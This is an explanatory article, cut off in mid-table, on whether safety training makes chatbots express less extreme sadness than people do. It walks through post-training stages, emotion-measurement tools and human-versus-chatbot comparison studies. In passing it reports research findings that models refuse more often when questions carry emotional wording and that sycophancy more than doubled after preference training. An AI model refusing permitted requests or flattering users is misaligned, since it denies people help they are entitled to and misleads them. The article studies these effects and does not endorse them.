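# Does safety training make chatbots express less extreme sadness than people do?

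## The claim and the training stages it concerns

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting human-written text, which includes a great deal about grief. Yet chatbots often describe loss, despair and fear more mildly than people do. Some researchers attribute this to safety training, the part of a chatbot's training that aims to prevent harmful output. They think that training a model to answer suicidal users with care also makes the sadness it writes elsewhere less extreme, including in fiction and role-play.

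Suppose someone types: "Write the letter a mother writes on the night after her child's funeral." Here are two possible openings, both invented for illustration. A raw one:

> I put your shoes back by the door tonight and then I lay on the hall floor and howled until the dog hid. I don't want to heal. I hate everyone who drove home today with their children in the back.

And a flattened one:

> The house is so quiet tonight, and I miss you more than words can say. I know the days ahead will be hard, but I will carry your light with me, and your love will help me find my way.

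Both letters are sad, but the grief in the flattened one is milder and soon eased. The writer says "more than words can say" instead of describing her grief, and by the second sentence she is already taking comfort in the future. Many bereaved parents write letters like that, so one mild letter from a chatbot proves nothing. The claim is about how often each kind appears over hundreds of letters.

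### Three claims in one

The hypothesis is that chatbots express extreme sadness less often or less intensely than people do when given the same writing task, and that their safety training is a cause.

*Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) states the claim clearly. The paper presents a small model built to play depressed therapy clients so that trainee counsellors can practise on it. Its introduction argues that developers optimise general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to be "positive, supportive, and safe", and that this limits depressive speech in a way that clever prompting cannot overcome. The paper gives this argument as a reason for building its own model and does not test it. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such simulators, cites *Eeyore* for the claim that safety training limits a model's ability to mimic depressive speech, but leaves out "positive"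 and "supportive". The omission matters because the hypothesis contains three claims of increasing strength, and evidence for a weaker one is easily mistaken for evidence for a stronger one.

The weakest claim, the *dampening claim*, is that chatbots express less extreme sadness than people do. Dampening here means any reduction in the strength or frequency of expressed negative emotion, whatever its cause. Testing the claim requires chatbot and human text on the same task, at similar length, with enough of both for rare extremes to appear. It does not require knowing how the developer trained the model.

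The *post-training claim* adds that post-training causes chatbots to express less extreme sadness than people do. Post-training is everything a developer does to turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot, or instruct model. Testing the claim requires comparing an instruct model with its own base model on the same task. A gap between chatbots and people is not enough to show this cause, since the base model may already write more mildly than people. For example, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* that four chatbots toned down negative social media posts, but they could not tell whether pretraining data, fine-tuning or the context of the discussion was responsible.

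The strongest claim is the *safety-training claim*, that the safety part of post-training causes the dampening. A helpful-only model, which a developer post-trains to follow instructions without the safety examples, is a better comparison for testing this claim than a base model. A base model is the wrong comparison because it lacks all of post-training, not just the safety part. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes making a helpful-only model from GPT-4o by filtering safety-relevant queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then training the model against a reward model to answer every query. The second step also trains the model to comply, so if such a model wrote sadder letters, the extra compliance might be part of the reason. The cleanest design would vary only the safety examples.

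### How a chatbot is made, and where the wording could change

Commercial developers publish little about their training, so the open model family Olmo 3 is a convenient guide. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how pretraining, then midtraining, then an extension to longer texts produce the base model, which next goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and finally reinforcement learning.

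In pretraining, before anyone trains it to be an assistant, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. If the text so far looks like a post on a bereavement forum, the model will most likely continue the post in the poster's state of mind. Its emotional range at this stage depends on what the collection contains. A filter that removes graphic or abusive pages could also remove some raw grief, and a collection heavy with news and reference works will contain less of it. Either would make a base model milder than people, even without post-training.

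Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still predicts text, but the text now consists of prompts paired with example answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), describing a closely related recipe, says this stage teaches the model to follow instructions and produce well-formatted responses. The model also picks up the tone of the examples, so if the answers to sad prompts are composed and consoling, it will learn to answer that way. Most of the examples have nothing to do with safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 procedure, used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. Of these, 302,406 came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,957 came from CoCoNot, one of the safety sets. When an existing chatbot's answers serve as examples, a new model can inherit that chatbot's restraint, along with any effects of its safety training, even if the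 new model's own safety examples are removed.

Preference training then makes answers that someone, or something, judged better more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains on the pairs themselves. For each pair it minimises

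$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)
$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. The two fractions compare the probability the model in training (π_θ) gives each answer with the probability a frozen copy of the starting model (π_ref) gives it. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

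The formula does not refer to harm or mood. If the preferred answers happen to be calmer than the rejected ones, training favours calm, even if they were preferred for another reason. A rater might choose the consoling funeral letter because it reads smoothly. For much of the Olmo 3 data, no rater chose between the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 pairs used a large model's answer as the preferred one and a very small model's answer as the rejected one. Training on these pairs can teach a chatbot any habitual difference between the two models. The same paper reports that sycophancy, or agreement with users' mistaken or biased views, more than doubled after this stage. Ordinary preference training can therefore change a chatbot's manner in ways nobody chose. The reinforcement learning that follows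 in Olmo 3 rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct sum, so it is less obvious how it would affect a letter about a funeral.

Safety training refers to the examples and judgements, at any of these stages, that are meant to prevent harmful output. These include refusals for the model to imitate during supervised fine-tuning and pairs in which the careful answer is preferred to the dangerous one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that Olmo 3's unsafe answers fell steeply at supervised fine-tuning and then rose somewhat after DPO. Comparing a model before and after preference training is therefore not the same as comparing it before and after safety training.

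Guardrails are protections that developers add around the finished model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it uses both training and guardrails for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It trains Claude by reinforcement learning on human preferences and on data reflecting Anthropic's own idea of Claude's character. Its guardrails include guidance in the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation, and a classifier, a small model that scans conversations for signs of risk. The classifier also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner points the user to help. A system prompt could change a chatbot's wording, and an output filter could block a passage.

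Guardrails also vary from user to user. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes extra care over self-harm and graphic content for users under 18, and a plan to apply the under-18 version by default when the system cannot determine a user's age. The same funeral prompt could therefore produce different letters for two accounts using the same model. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. Anyone testing the claim about safety training has the same reason to leave it out.

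### Why safety training might reach sadness, and why it might not

The case for a link starts with the content of safety examples. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, forbids encouraging self-harm, and no user or developer can override that rule. The rule also covers indirect signs. In one example, a user who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy rope, and the approved reply offers support and a crisis line instead of answering. Many such examples could teach a model that bleak language calls for gentleness and hope, a broader association than anyone intended. The mother's raw letter shares much of its vocabulary with messages from people in danger.

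Overreach of this sort does happen. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that models can generalise from training in ways the company did not intend, and *EmoRSS* (2026) reports that adding emotional wording to a harmless question makes models refuse more often, sometimes offering reassurance instead of an answer. But those failures concern a user's own emotion. Writing a sad character is a different task, and it is a guess that the overreach extends to it.

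The rules give a model little reason to tone down a sad letter. They prohibit encouraging or enabling self-harm, but not depicting grief. The rule against extreme gore exempts artistic contexts, and another rule tells the model to comply when users ask it to translate or paraphrase sensitive text they have supplied. The mental health guidance treats cheerfulness as a fault in one of its examples, a bad reply telling a suicidal user that life holds many great things and that it is important to be positive. Low refusal rates are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that its Claude 4.5 models refused at most 0.075% of benign requests touching on suicide and self-harm, but a model can accept every request for a sad letter and still write each one mildly.

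The same document also contains style instructions that would flatten the mother's letter more directly. By default, the assistant should be "rationally optimistic" and warm, avoid purple prose and hyperbole, and sound polite enough for a user to show its answers to a coworker. OpenAI classes these as adjustable defaults, separate from the hard safety rules, and adds that safety boundaries and personality often need different training techniques. A request for a raw letter ought to override most of the style defaults by implication. The optimism default formally gives way only to an explicit instruction, though it includes a warning against sugar-coating. As written, the style defaults seem more likely to flatten the letter than the safety rules, which would do so only if training on them generalised in an unintended way. This is a reason to take the rival explanation seriously, but it doesn't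 establish that explanation, because OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the document.

### Whose sadness, and which part of the scale

Some of what looks like dampening is a chatbot declining to claim feelings. When a user mentions being a bit sad and asks how the assistant is doing, OpenAI's *Model Spec* marks it as a mistake for the assistant to reply that it gets down sometimes too. That reply would express emotion in the *assistant's voice*, meaning as the chatbot's own, and the developer has asked for little sadness there. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user is grieving for a father, and the approved reply offers sympathy and suggests a support group or a journal. That reply will look flat if it is scored against the writing of bereaved people, because it is meant to comfort someone rather than to express grief.

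The funeral letter and Eeyore's patients are examples of the *character's voice*, emotion the chatbot writes for a person it portrays. The hypothesis is more substantial here because no rule asks the character to be calm. In the closest parallel, *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) attributes unconvincing villains to safety alignment. But villains deceive and manipulate, which safety training explicitly targets, and a grieving mother does neither. Results for one voice also don't necessarily apply to the other. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, found that post-training raised expressed distress in one model family and lowered it in two others, but they measured the assistant's voice, in models whose answers users kept rejecting.

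The claim concerns extreme sadness, and averages can hide differences in how often it occurs. Suppose ten letters by people score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 9 and 9 for sadness on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 5. A chatbot whose ten letters score 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 has the same average but no letter above 6, so a study that reports only averages would find no dampening. Another chatbot might score 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 9 and 9, which lowers the average to 3.6 but includes as many 9s as the people's letters. The hypothesis predicts the first chatbot's pattern or something close to it. To detect that pattern, researchers need far more than ten letters, and they need to measure the tail rate, which is the share of texts that pass a threshold for "extreme" fixed in advance.

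## Measuring sadness and distress in text

To work out a tail rate, researchers need a number for how sad each letter is. Several instruments produce one, and they can disagree widely about the same text. Here are two more invented passages by the bereaved mother, each exactly twenty words long. In this one she names her feelings:

> I cried until morning. I hate this house. People say it is normal to be sad. I never stop crying.

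In this one she only lists what she does:

> I washed her school shirts this morning. I ironed them. I will do it again tomorrow. There is nothing else.

A reader who knows about the funeral may well find the calm passage the bleaker of the two.

### Counting words

The simplest method is to count emotional words. Psychologists often use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that looks up each word of a text in a set of word lists. The *LIWC2015 Development Manual* (2018) gives the example of "cried", which is on five lists (sadness, negative emotion, overall affect, verbs and past focus), so each occurrence adds one to all five counts. Some entries are stems, so one entry can match "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest". The program reports each count as a percentage of all the words in the text.

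The mother's passages are short enough to score by hand. *‘I am tired, sad and kind’*, a study of depressive symptoms in adolescents, gives "crying" and "sad" as examples of LIWC's sadness words and "hate" as an anger word. Anger words also count towards negative emotion.

| | Openly sad passage | Calm passage |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness words | 3 (15%) | 0 |
| All negative emotion words | 4 (20%) | 0 |
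| "I" | 3 (15%) | 3 (15%) |
| Negations | 1, "never" (5%) | 1, "nothing" (5%) |

The calm passage scores zero for sadness by word count. The openly sad passage scores slightly too high because the count includes "sad" from the sentence about what other people say.

This kind of overcounting is common. *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (McDonnell, Owen and Bantum, 2020) compared LIWC with trained human coders on 165,754 words that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. The 2015 version of LIWC found 86% of the words the coders had marked as sad, but the coders had marked only 38% of the words it counted as sad. Like LIWC, the coders looked for individual words, so we can learn little from these figures about despair that no single word expresses.

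Sadness words are also rare, making up about 0.2% of the text even in the support group. At that rate, a 150-word letter contains 0.3 of them on average, so a single extra "cried" could move it into the tail of the distribution.

Counting sadness words can create or hide a gap between chatbots and people, depending on how each writes. Human writers often understate sadness, for instance in stories about relationships. If chatbots name the feeling ("my heart is heavy with grief") where people describe a chore such as ironing, the count will make the chatbots' writing look sadder than it is and hide any dampening from safety training.

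### Scoring intensity

A word count also treats all the words on a list as equally strong. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, point out that LIWC gives "exceptional" and "okay" the same credit. To fix this they had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and kept about 7,500. "Horrible" scores −2.5, "sucks" −1.5 and "great" 3.1. Their program, VADER, looks up each word and adjusts its score using five rules, which cover exclamation marks, capital letters, intensifiers such as "very", the word "but", and negation. It then adds the scores up and squeezes the sum *s* into the range from −1 to 1:

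$$
\text{compound score} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}}
$$

This formula measures extreme sadness poorly. A text whose only rated word is "horrible" scores −0.54. Four uses of "horrible" score −0.93 and eight score −0.98, so the score barely changes among very negative texts, where differences matter most. A long letter can also score close to −1 because it contains many mildly negative words. The negation rule reverses the sign of an emotional word that closely follows "never" or "not", so "never stop crying" counts as pleasant. The calm passage contains no rated words and scores exactly 0. VADER does better on the tweets it was designed for, where its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of 20 human raters, about as well as a single rater's did.

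Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of relying on a fixed word list. Many learn from GoEmotions, a set of 58,011 Reddit comments. Three to five people labelled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions, including sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment, or as neutral. A classifier gives a passage a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the human labels as closely as possible. Because it processes whole sentences, it can in principle detect sadness in a passage that has no sad words.

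Its numbers measure confidence that a label applies, though, which is different from how strong the emotion is. "I'm a bit sad today" is plainly sad and could score as high as a howl of grief. Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026), in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, tested how much this matters. Two annotators rated 1,177 short phrases from 0 to 100 for the intensity of eight emotions, and the researchers compared the ratings with the output of several models. Their measure of agreement, the concordance correlation coefficient, is

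$$
\text{agreement} = \frac{2r \cdot \mathrm{SD}_1 \cdot \mathrm{SD}_2}{(m_1 - m_2)^2 + \mathrm{SD}_1^2 + \mathrm{SD}_2^2}
$$

where *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, the SDs are their standard deviations (how widely they spread) and the *m*s are their averages. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls when an instrument ranks texts correctly but bunches them together. An instrument with a perfect ranking, the right average and half the right spread gets 0.8 instead of 1.

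On sadness, a widely used GoEmotions classifier scored 0.34 and GPT-4 scored 0.66. The classifier's training labels may not be the only problem, since a similar small model that the researchers trained directly on intensity ratings scored only 0.28. However, that model had only 706 training phrases.

Other researchers rate emotion on two general scales: *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and *arousal*, how activated or intense it is. Both of the mother's passages have low valence, but the openly sad one has much higher arousal. A study that defines extreme sadness as very low valence plus high arousal would therefore miss the calm passage, while a study that uses valence alone could include it. Arousal is also harder for models to rate. GPT-4's agreement with Fabozzi and colleagues' annotators was 0.93 for valence and 0.54 for arousal.

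### Language models as judges

The most flexible instrument is another language model, which rates the text on a scale by following a researcher's instructions. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders measured distress this way, using a frustration scale from 0 to 10. The meaning of a rating depends on the instructions. A model may rate the calm passage as mild when asked how the mother feels, but higher when asked how the passage makes a reader feel.

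The best evidence for using language models as judges comes from Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024), in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*. Across two studies, 467 people answered nine open questions about their previous two weeks. Human raters scored the answers for positive and negative tone, and so did GPT-3.5, on a scale from 0 to 10. People's average scores from the model correlated with the human scores at 0.96 in both studies. LIWC's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.75 and 0.71.

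Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. They had four models label 2,000 GoEmotions comments, 40 times each, and compared how often a model chose each emotion for a comment with how often people did. The correlations were 0.35 to 0.39 for sadness and 0.10 to 0.22 for grief. On a second set of texts, where models rated valence and arousal, they were 0.49 to 0.67 for valence and 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal.

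Differences between the two tests explain much of the gap. Hur and colleagues asked only about overall tone and averaged nine answers per person, which cancels out many errors. Inoshita and colleagues used single Reddit comments without context and offered 28 labels. In the full collection, all the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of comments. Only 23 of the 2,000 comments had a grief label from any annotator, so the grief figures are very uncertain. The four models were also small, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger models may do better. So a model judge can probably tell a gloomy writer from a cheerful one, but its ability to identify the most grief-stricken letters is mostly untested.

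### Wording linked to depression

Psychologists have also looked for wording that distinguishes depressed people from others. These markers offer another way to check whether a chatbot portrays depression realistically, but some are much better established than others.

The link with negative words is the most reliable. Hur and colleagues cite earlier studies in which depressed people used more negative emotion words on social media and in text messages. In both of their own studies, people whose LIWC scores were more negative had more depressive symptoms at the time, with correlations of −0.52 and −0.47. Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder*, found the same link in Romanian. They asked 62 medicated patients and 43 people without depression to describe something they enjoyed for about five minutes. Negative emotion words made up 2.40% of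 the typical patient's speech and 1.54% of the comparison group's. For sadness words alone, the figures were 0.76% and 0.38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Such words are less reliable for predicting who will get worse. In Hur and colleagues' first study, LIWC's negative emotion, anxiety and anger words predicted a rise in symptoms three weeks later, but none of the three did in the second study. GPT-3.5's ratings of the same answers predicted changes in symptoms in both studies, which suggests the answers contained information about mood that the word lists did not capture.

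Evidence that depression is linked to greater use of "I", "me" and "my" is mixed. Several studies that Hur and colleagues cite found this link, especially when people write about personal matters. Their own measure combined avoidance of first-person singular pronouns with avoidance of the present tense. People who scored higher on it had slightly fewer symptoms, with correlations of −0.16 and −0.11. Trifu and colleagues found no difference in the use of "I", but Romanian speakers often omit the pronoun because the verb ending shows who is acting, which may have made a link harder to detect.

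Patients in the Romanian study used more negations than the comparison group (5.34% of words against 3.71%). However, the patients were typically 19 years older and had four fewer years of education, and Trifu and colleagues note that education and sex were associated with some of the differences they found, so the result needs repeating in better-matched groups. They also cite earlier work that found more absolute terms, such as "always" and "never", in depression. In their own data, they found no difference in LIWC's nearest category, words expressing certainty. That category overlaps only partly with absolute terms, so this is at most a weak failure to replicate.

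None of these markers measures how extreme a particular text is. The mother's two passages have the same share of "I" and of negations. A chatbot could use "I" and negations as often as depressed people do and still express only mild despair.

### Why averages can hide the effect

Suppose now that an instrument works perfectly. It scores sadness from 0 to 10, and a text counts as extreme if it scores above 7. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the tail rate is

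$$
P(\text{score} > 7) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{7 - \mu}{\sigma}\right)
$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Human texts in this example have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is then (7 − 3)/2 = 2 standard deviations above the mean, and about 2.3% of human texts pass it. Here are the human texts beside those of two imaginary models:

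| | Mean | Standard deviation | Share above 7 | Extreme texts per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 228 |
| Narrow model | 3 | 1 | 0.003% | 0.3 |
| Milder model | 2.5 | 2 | 1.2% | 122 |

The narrow model's texts are exactly as sad as human texts on average, but the threshold for extreme sadness is four standard deviations above the model's mean, and its extreme texts are about 700 times rarer than in human writing. The milder model's average is only half a point lower than the human average, but it produces about half as many extreme texts as people do.

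Real scores will not follow a bell curve exactly, because they can't fall below 0 and often bunch at the low end, with a long tail of high scores. This would change the percentages, but averages would still be a poor guide to the tail.

Studies still have a practical reason to report averages, because measuring tail rates takes far more text. At the conventional 5% significance level, researchers would need about 250 texts each from people and the milder model to have an 80% chance of detecting the model's lower average, and about 2,400 each to have the same chance of detecting its lower tail rate. With only 100 human letters, there is a one in ten chance that none would pass the threshold. A study with a few dozen texts per group can reveal little about extreme sadness, however good its instrument is. But if it reports the spread of scores as well as the average, readers can at least spot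 something like the narrow model.

### Errors that could create or hide a gap

Measurement errors could look like dampening, especially if they affect chatbot text more than human text. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, trained an emotion classifier on human posts and tested it on tweets that six chatbots had written to express ten emotions. Performance was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many cases of each emotion a classifier finds with how often its labels are right. The classifier scored 0.77 on human posts but 0.18 on the chatbots' tweets, where random guessing would score about 0.1. The tweets did carry consistent emotional signals, because a classifier trained on them scored 0.77 on other chatbot tweets, though only 0.21 on human posts.

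If a classifier like the first one failed to recognise sadness in chatbot letters, it would undercount the sad letters and make chatbots seem less sad than people, or exaggerate a real gap. An F1 score doesn't show whether the classifier mostly misses sad chatbot texts or mostly finds sadness where there is none, so researchers would need to check. Alsadhan's prompts also told the chatbots, but not the human writers, to avoid naming the emotion or using direct synonyms, which may explain part of the drop.

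The same restriction makes Alsadhan's word counts hard to interpret. On LIWC's Tone scale, low scores are very negative and scores near 100 are very positive. Sad human posts scored 1.00, sad tweets by the chatbot Jais scored 3.45, and sad tweets by DeepSeek scored 96.42. A tweet about a dead husband's favourite mug, and how he loved his morning coffee, would score high because it contains positive words and no negative ones. The paper reports scores only for models that were especially close to the human score or far from it, so DeepSeek's figure isn't typical of chatbots.

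Random errors by a judge tend to make a gap look smaller instead. If random error with a standard deviation of 2 were added to every score for the people and the narrow model in the worked example, the judge's scores for human texts would still correlate at about 0.7 with the true ones, far better than the grief correlations that Inoshita and colleagues found. But 7.9% of human texts and 3.7% of the model's would pass the threshold, so a 700-fold difference would look like a twofold one.

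A judge that rarely gives extreme scores also hides differences between chatbots and people. In Inoshita and colleagues' test of valence and arousal ratings, Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error of the four models, but its ratings spread only about half as widely as people's. In the worked example, halving the spread of the human scores would cut the share of human texts past the threshold from 2.3% to 0.003%, leaving almost none to compare. Researchers can largely avoid this by first having the judge score a separate set of human texts, then setting the threshold to capture, for example, the saddest 2% of them.

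Safety measures in the judge itself could have a similar effect. Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, had four open models label Chinese social media posts about the war in Ukraine as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. Experts had classed most of the posts as pro-Russian, but all four models labelled the majority neutral. The bias was strongest in the models with the strictest "guardrails", which in the paper include both safety training and added protections. But the differences were small, and even Falcon, which readily completed offensive prompts, showed the bias. This suggests that something besides safety training contributed to it.

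If a judge with this bias scored letters from both people and chatbots, it would rate the most distressed letters as closer to neutral than they are. If people wrote most of those letters, the bias would hide dampening by the chatbots. If people scored the human letters and the judge scored only the chatbot ones, the bias would create a false gap. But Rogers and Zhang studied political stance, and the results for emotion are different. In Inoshita and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B chose "neutral" less often than people did, by 12, 4 and 14 percentage points. Only Qwen3-8B chose it more often, by 16 points. The size and direction of the bias therefore depend on the judge. To check for it, researchers can ask people to rate a sample of human and chatbot letters without knowing which is which, then compare the judge's errors on the two groups.

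## Chatbot writing set beside separate human writing

The most direct test of the dampening claim is to collect texts by people, have a model write on similar subjects, and score both. Researchers have done this with news, academic prose, fiction, wordplay and posts about relationships. Most found that chatbots write more positively than people. It is far less settled whether chatbots also write less negatively. The first finding doesn't imply the second, because a text can gain positive words without losing negative ones.

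### News

One of the earlier comparisons, *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024), used six base models, which had no safety training. They were Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and four sizes of the original LLaMA. The researchers gathered 13,371 New York Times articles published after the models' release, so the models could not have memorised them. They gave each model an article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, and let it write up to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A classifier then gave each human and model paragraph a single label.

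| Label | People | Six base models |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 10.8% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Disgust | 9.4% | 7.2–8.3% |
| Anger | 8.0% | 6.1–7.7% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 8.8–9.7% |
| Joy | 8.3% | 8.5–9.8% |
| Neutral | 52.2% | 53.7–56.6% |

The models wrote 14% to 23% fewer fearful paragraphs than the journalists did. Safety training cannot explain that difference, so if a chatbot built on such a model also writes too little fear, part of the shortfall may come from that model.

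Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suspect that LLaMA's developers removed fearful and hostile writing when they filtered toxic pages out of the pretraining data. But the largest LLaMA came closer to the human figures for fear and disgust than the smallest did, despite the same filtering, so the filter probably isn't the whole explanation. The task may also have contributed. A journalist writes the opening paragraph knowing the whole story, while the model had to infer the effects of a flood or shooting from a headline.

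By contrast, all six models produced slightly more paragraphs classified as sad than the journalists did, although the difference for the largest LLaMA is small enough to be chance. Base models therefore do not seem to express sadness less often than people, at least in news. Their sad paragraphs could still be milder, since the classifier did not score intensity.

In *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026) tested three instruct models on Portuguese news. They chose about 200 human articles, half factual and half fake, and described each story to the models in a sentence or so without quoting the original. They counted words with a Portuguese version of LIWC. The table shows how often the chatbots used each kind of word relative to people, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

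| | Factual: GPT-4o | Factual: Mistral Large | Factual: Llama 3.3 | Fake: GPT-4o | Fake: Mistral Large | Fake: Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | +114%* | +119%* | +133%* | +70%* | +77%* | +79%* |
| All negative emotion | +40% | +20% | +44% | +5% | +9% | +22% |
| Anxiety | +57% | +5% | +20% | −46%* | −44%* | −39%* |
| Anger | −15%* | −23%* | −19% | −33%* | −51%* | −40%* |
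| Sadness | −31%* | −23% | −39%* | −18%* | −17%* | +37% |

The overall count of negative emotion words does not support the paper's summary, which describes human texts as more negative. Chatbot texts had more of these words in all six comparisons, though none of the differences was significant. Anger and sadness words were rarer in chatbot texts in most conditions, so the chatbots probably used more negative words that belong to none of the three narrower lists.

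The fall in sadness words best fits the hypothesis, but it may be tiny in absolute terms. If sadness words were as rare in these articles as in the cancer support group, a 31% fall would remove about one word from every four 400-word articles.

Anxiety words fell only in the fake news. Rodrigues and colleagues note that people who write fake news use negative emotion to provoke readers, and a chatbot given a neutral one-line description of the story has no such motive to imitate. So people's reasons for writing may explain part of this gap.

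### Other kinds of writing

Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, covered a wider range of *registers*, the varieties of language used in particular situations. Their 8,290 human texts came from blogs, film and television, speech, fiction, news and academic writing. They gave GPT-4o about 500 words of each text, had it write the next 500, and compared its continuation with the human author's. A GoEmotions classifier scored every sentence.

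Across all six registers GPT-4o expressed approval and admiration about twice as often as people, and sadness and disapproval less often. The gap was widest in academic writing, where results for several chatbots are available:

| Share of academic sentences | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 88.6% | 65.5% | 84.1% | 73.0% | 71.2% |
| Approval | 8.3% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
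| Admiration | 1.0% | 5.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Disapproval | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Llama approved more than twice as often as people but disapproved almost exactly as often as they did, so a chatbot can praise more without criticizing less. Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini approved half as often as GPT-4o, so a result for one chatbot may not hold for its successor.

GPT-4o's academic prose is also more emotional than people's, which is the opposite of what "flattened" suggests. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier comparisons, reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that studies conflict on whether it contains more or less positive and negative sentiment. It also cites a study in which AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones.

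In *Making Sense of “Cozy Chaos”*, Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu compared 24 students with 24 language models on eight creative writing tasks, such as inventing words or completing the phrase "a sea of". Students completed the phrase with "broken hearts" and "never ending troubles", while one model wrote "endless serenity". When a sentiment classifier scored each participant's collected answers, 12 of the 15 most negative sets were by students and 12 of the 15 most positive were by models. If students and models did not differ, a split that uneven among the most negative sets would occur about once in a hundred times. The students' answers also scored nine times as high as the models' for words about death and twice as high for words about illness.

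This is fairly good evidence that people choose darker material when a task leaves the choice to them. It is weaker evidence about extreme sadness, because the answers were a few words long and often ironic, and the 15 most negative sets make up nearly a third of the sample. All the students were also writing in a second language.

In longer fiction, the difference may lie in the plot as well as the wording. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped which characters in a story were on good or bad terms. Relationships were more positive on average in model-written stories, and human stories had denser networks of hostile relationships. A chatbot's stories could therefore be milder than a novelist's even if it described each quarrel as fiercely, because its characters quarrel less.

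### Kim's relationship stories

The largest comparison, Kim's (2026) *Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives*, concerns how people write about their relationships. It uses posts from 2012 to 2023, averaging 460 words, on r/relationships, a Reddit forum about romantic and other personal relationships. Kim scored each post from 0 to 10 for the complexity of its storytelling and for what the paper calls affective intensity, then looked at how people combined the two.

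Kim's *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)* (2026), the paper that documents the data, gives both formulas. Complexity starts from a raw score:

$$
\text{raw complexity} = 0.1 \times \text{variance of sentence length} + \text{transitions} + 1.5 \times \text{reinterpretations}
$$

Transitions are words such as "but", "then" and "because". Reinterpretations are phrases such as "I realized" and "maybe", which suggest that the writer is rethinking events. Kim rescales the result so that the bottom 1% of posts score 0 and the top 1% score 10. The other score comes from VADER, the word-rating program:

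$$
\text{affective intensity} = 5 \times (\text{VADER compound score} + 1)
$$

Despite its name, this score measures how positive a post is, not how intense its emotion is. The formula gives 0 to the most negative post, 5 to a neutral one and 10 to the most positive. Kim's main paper nevertheless treats a high score as strong emotion and a low score as weak emotion, so a post full of despair counts as having almost no emotion. Dolan's (2026) news report on the study, *A new study mapped 350,000 relationship stories and found a communication style*, repeats that reading.

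The mistake changes the meaning of the four patterns Kim identified. Kim subtracted the VADER-based score from the complexity score and looked for posts where the two scores differed widely. The last column of this table describes the posts according to the formula.

| Kim's name for the pattern | Posts | Average complexity | Average VADER-based score | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
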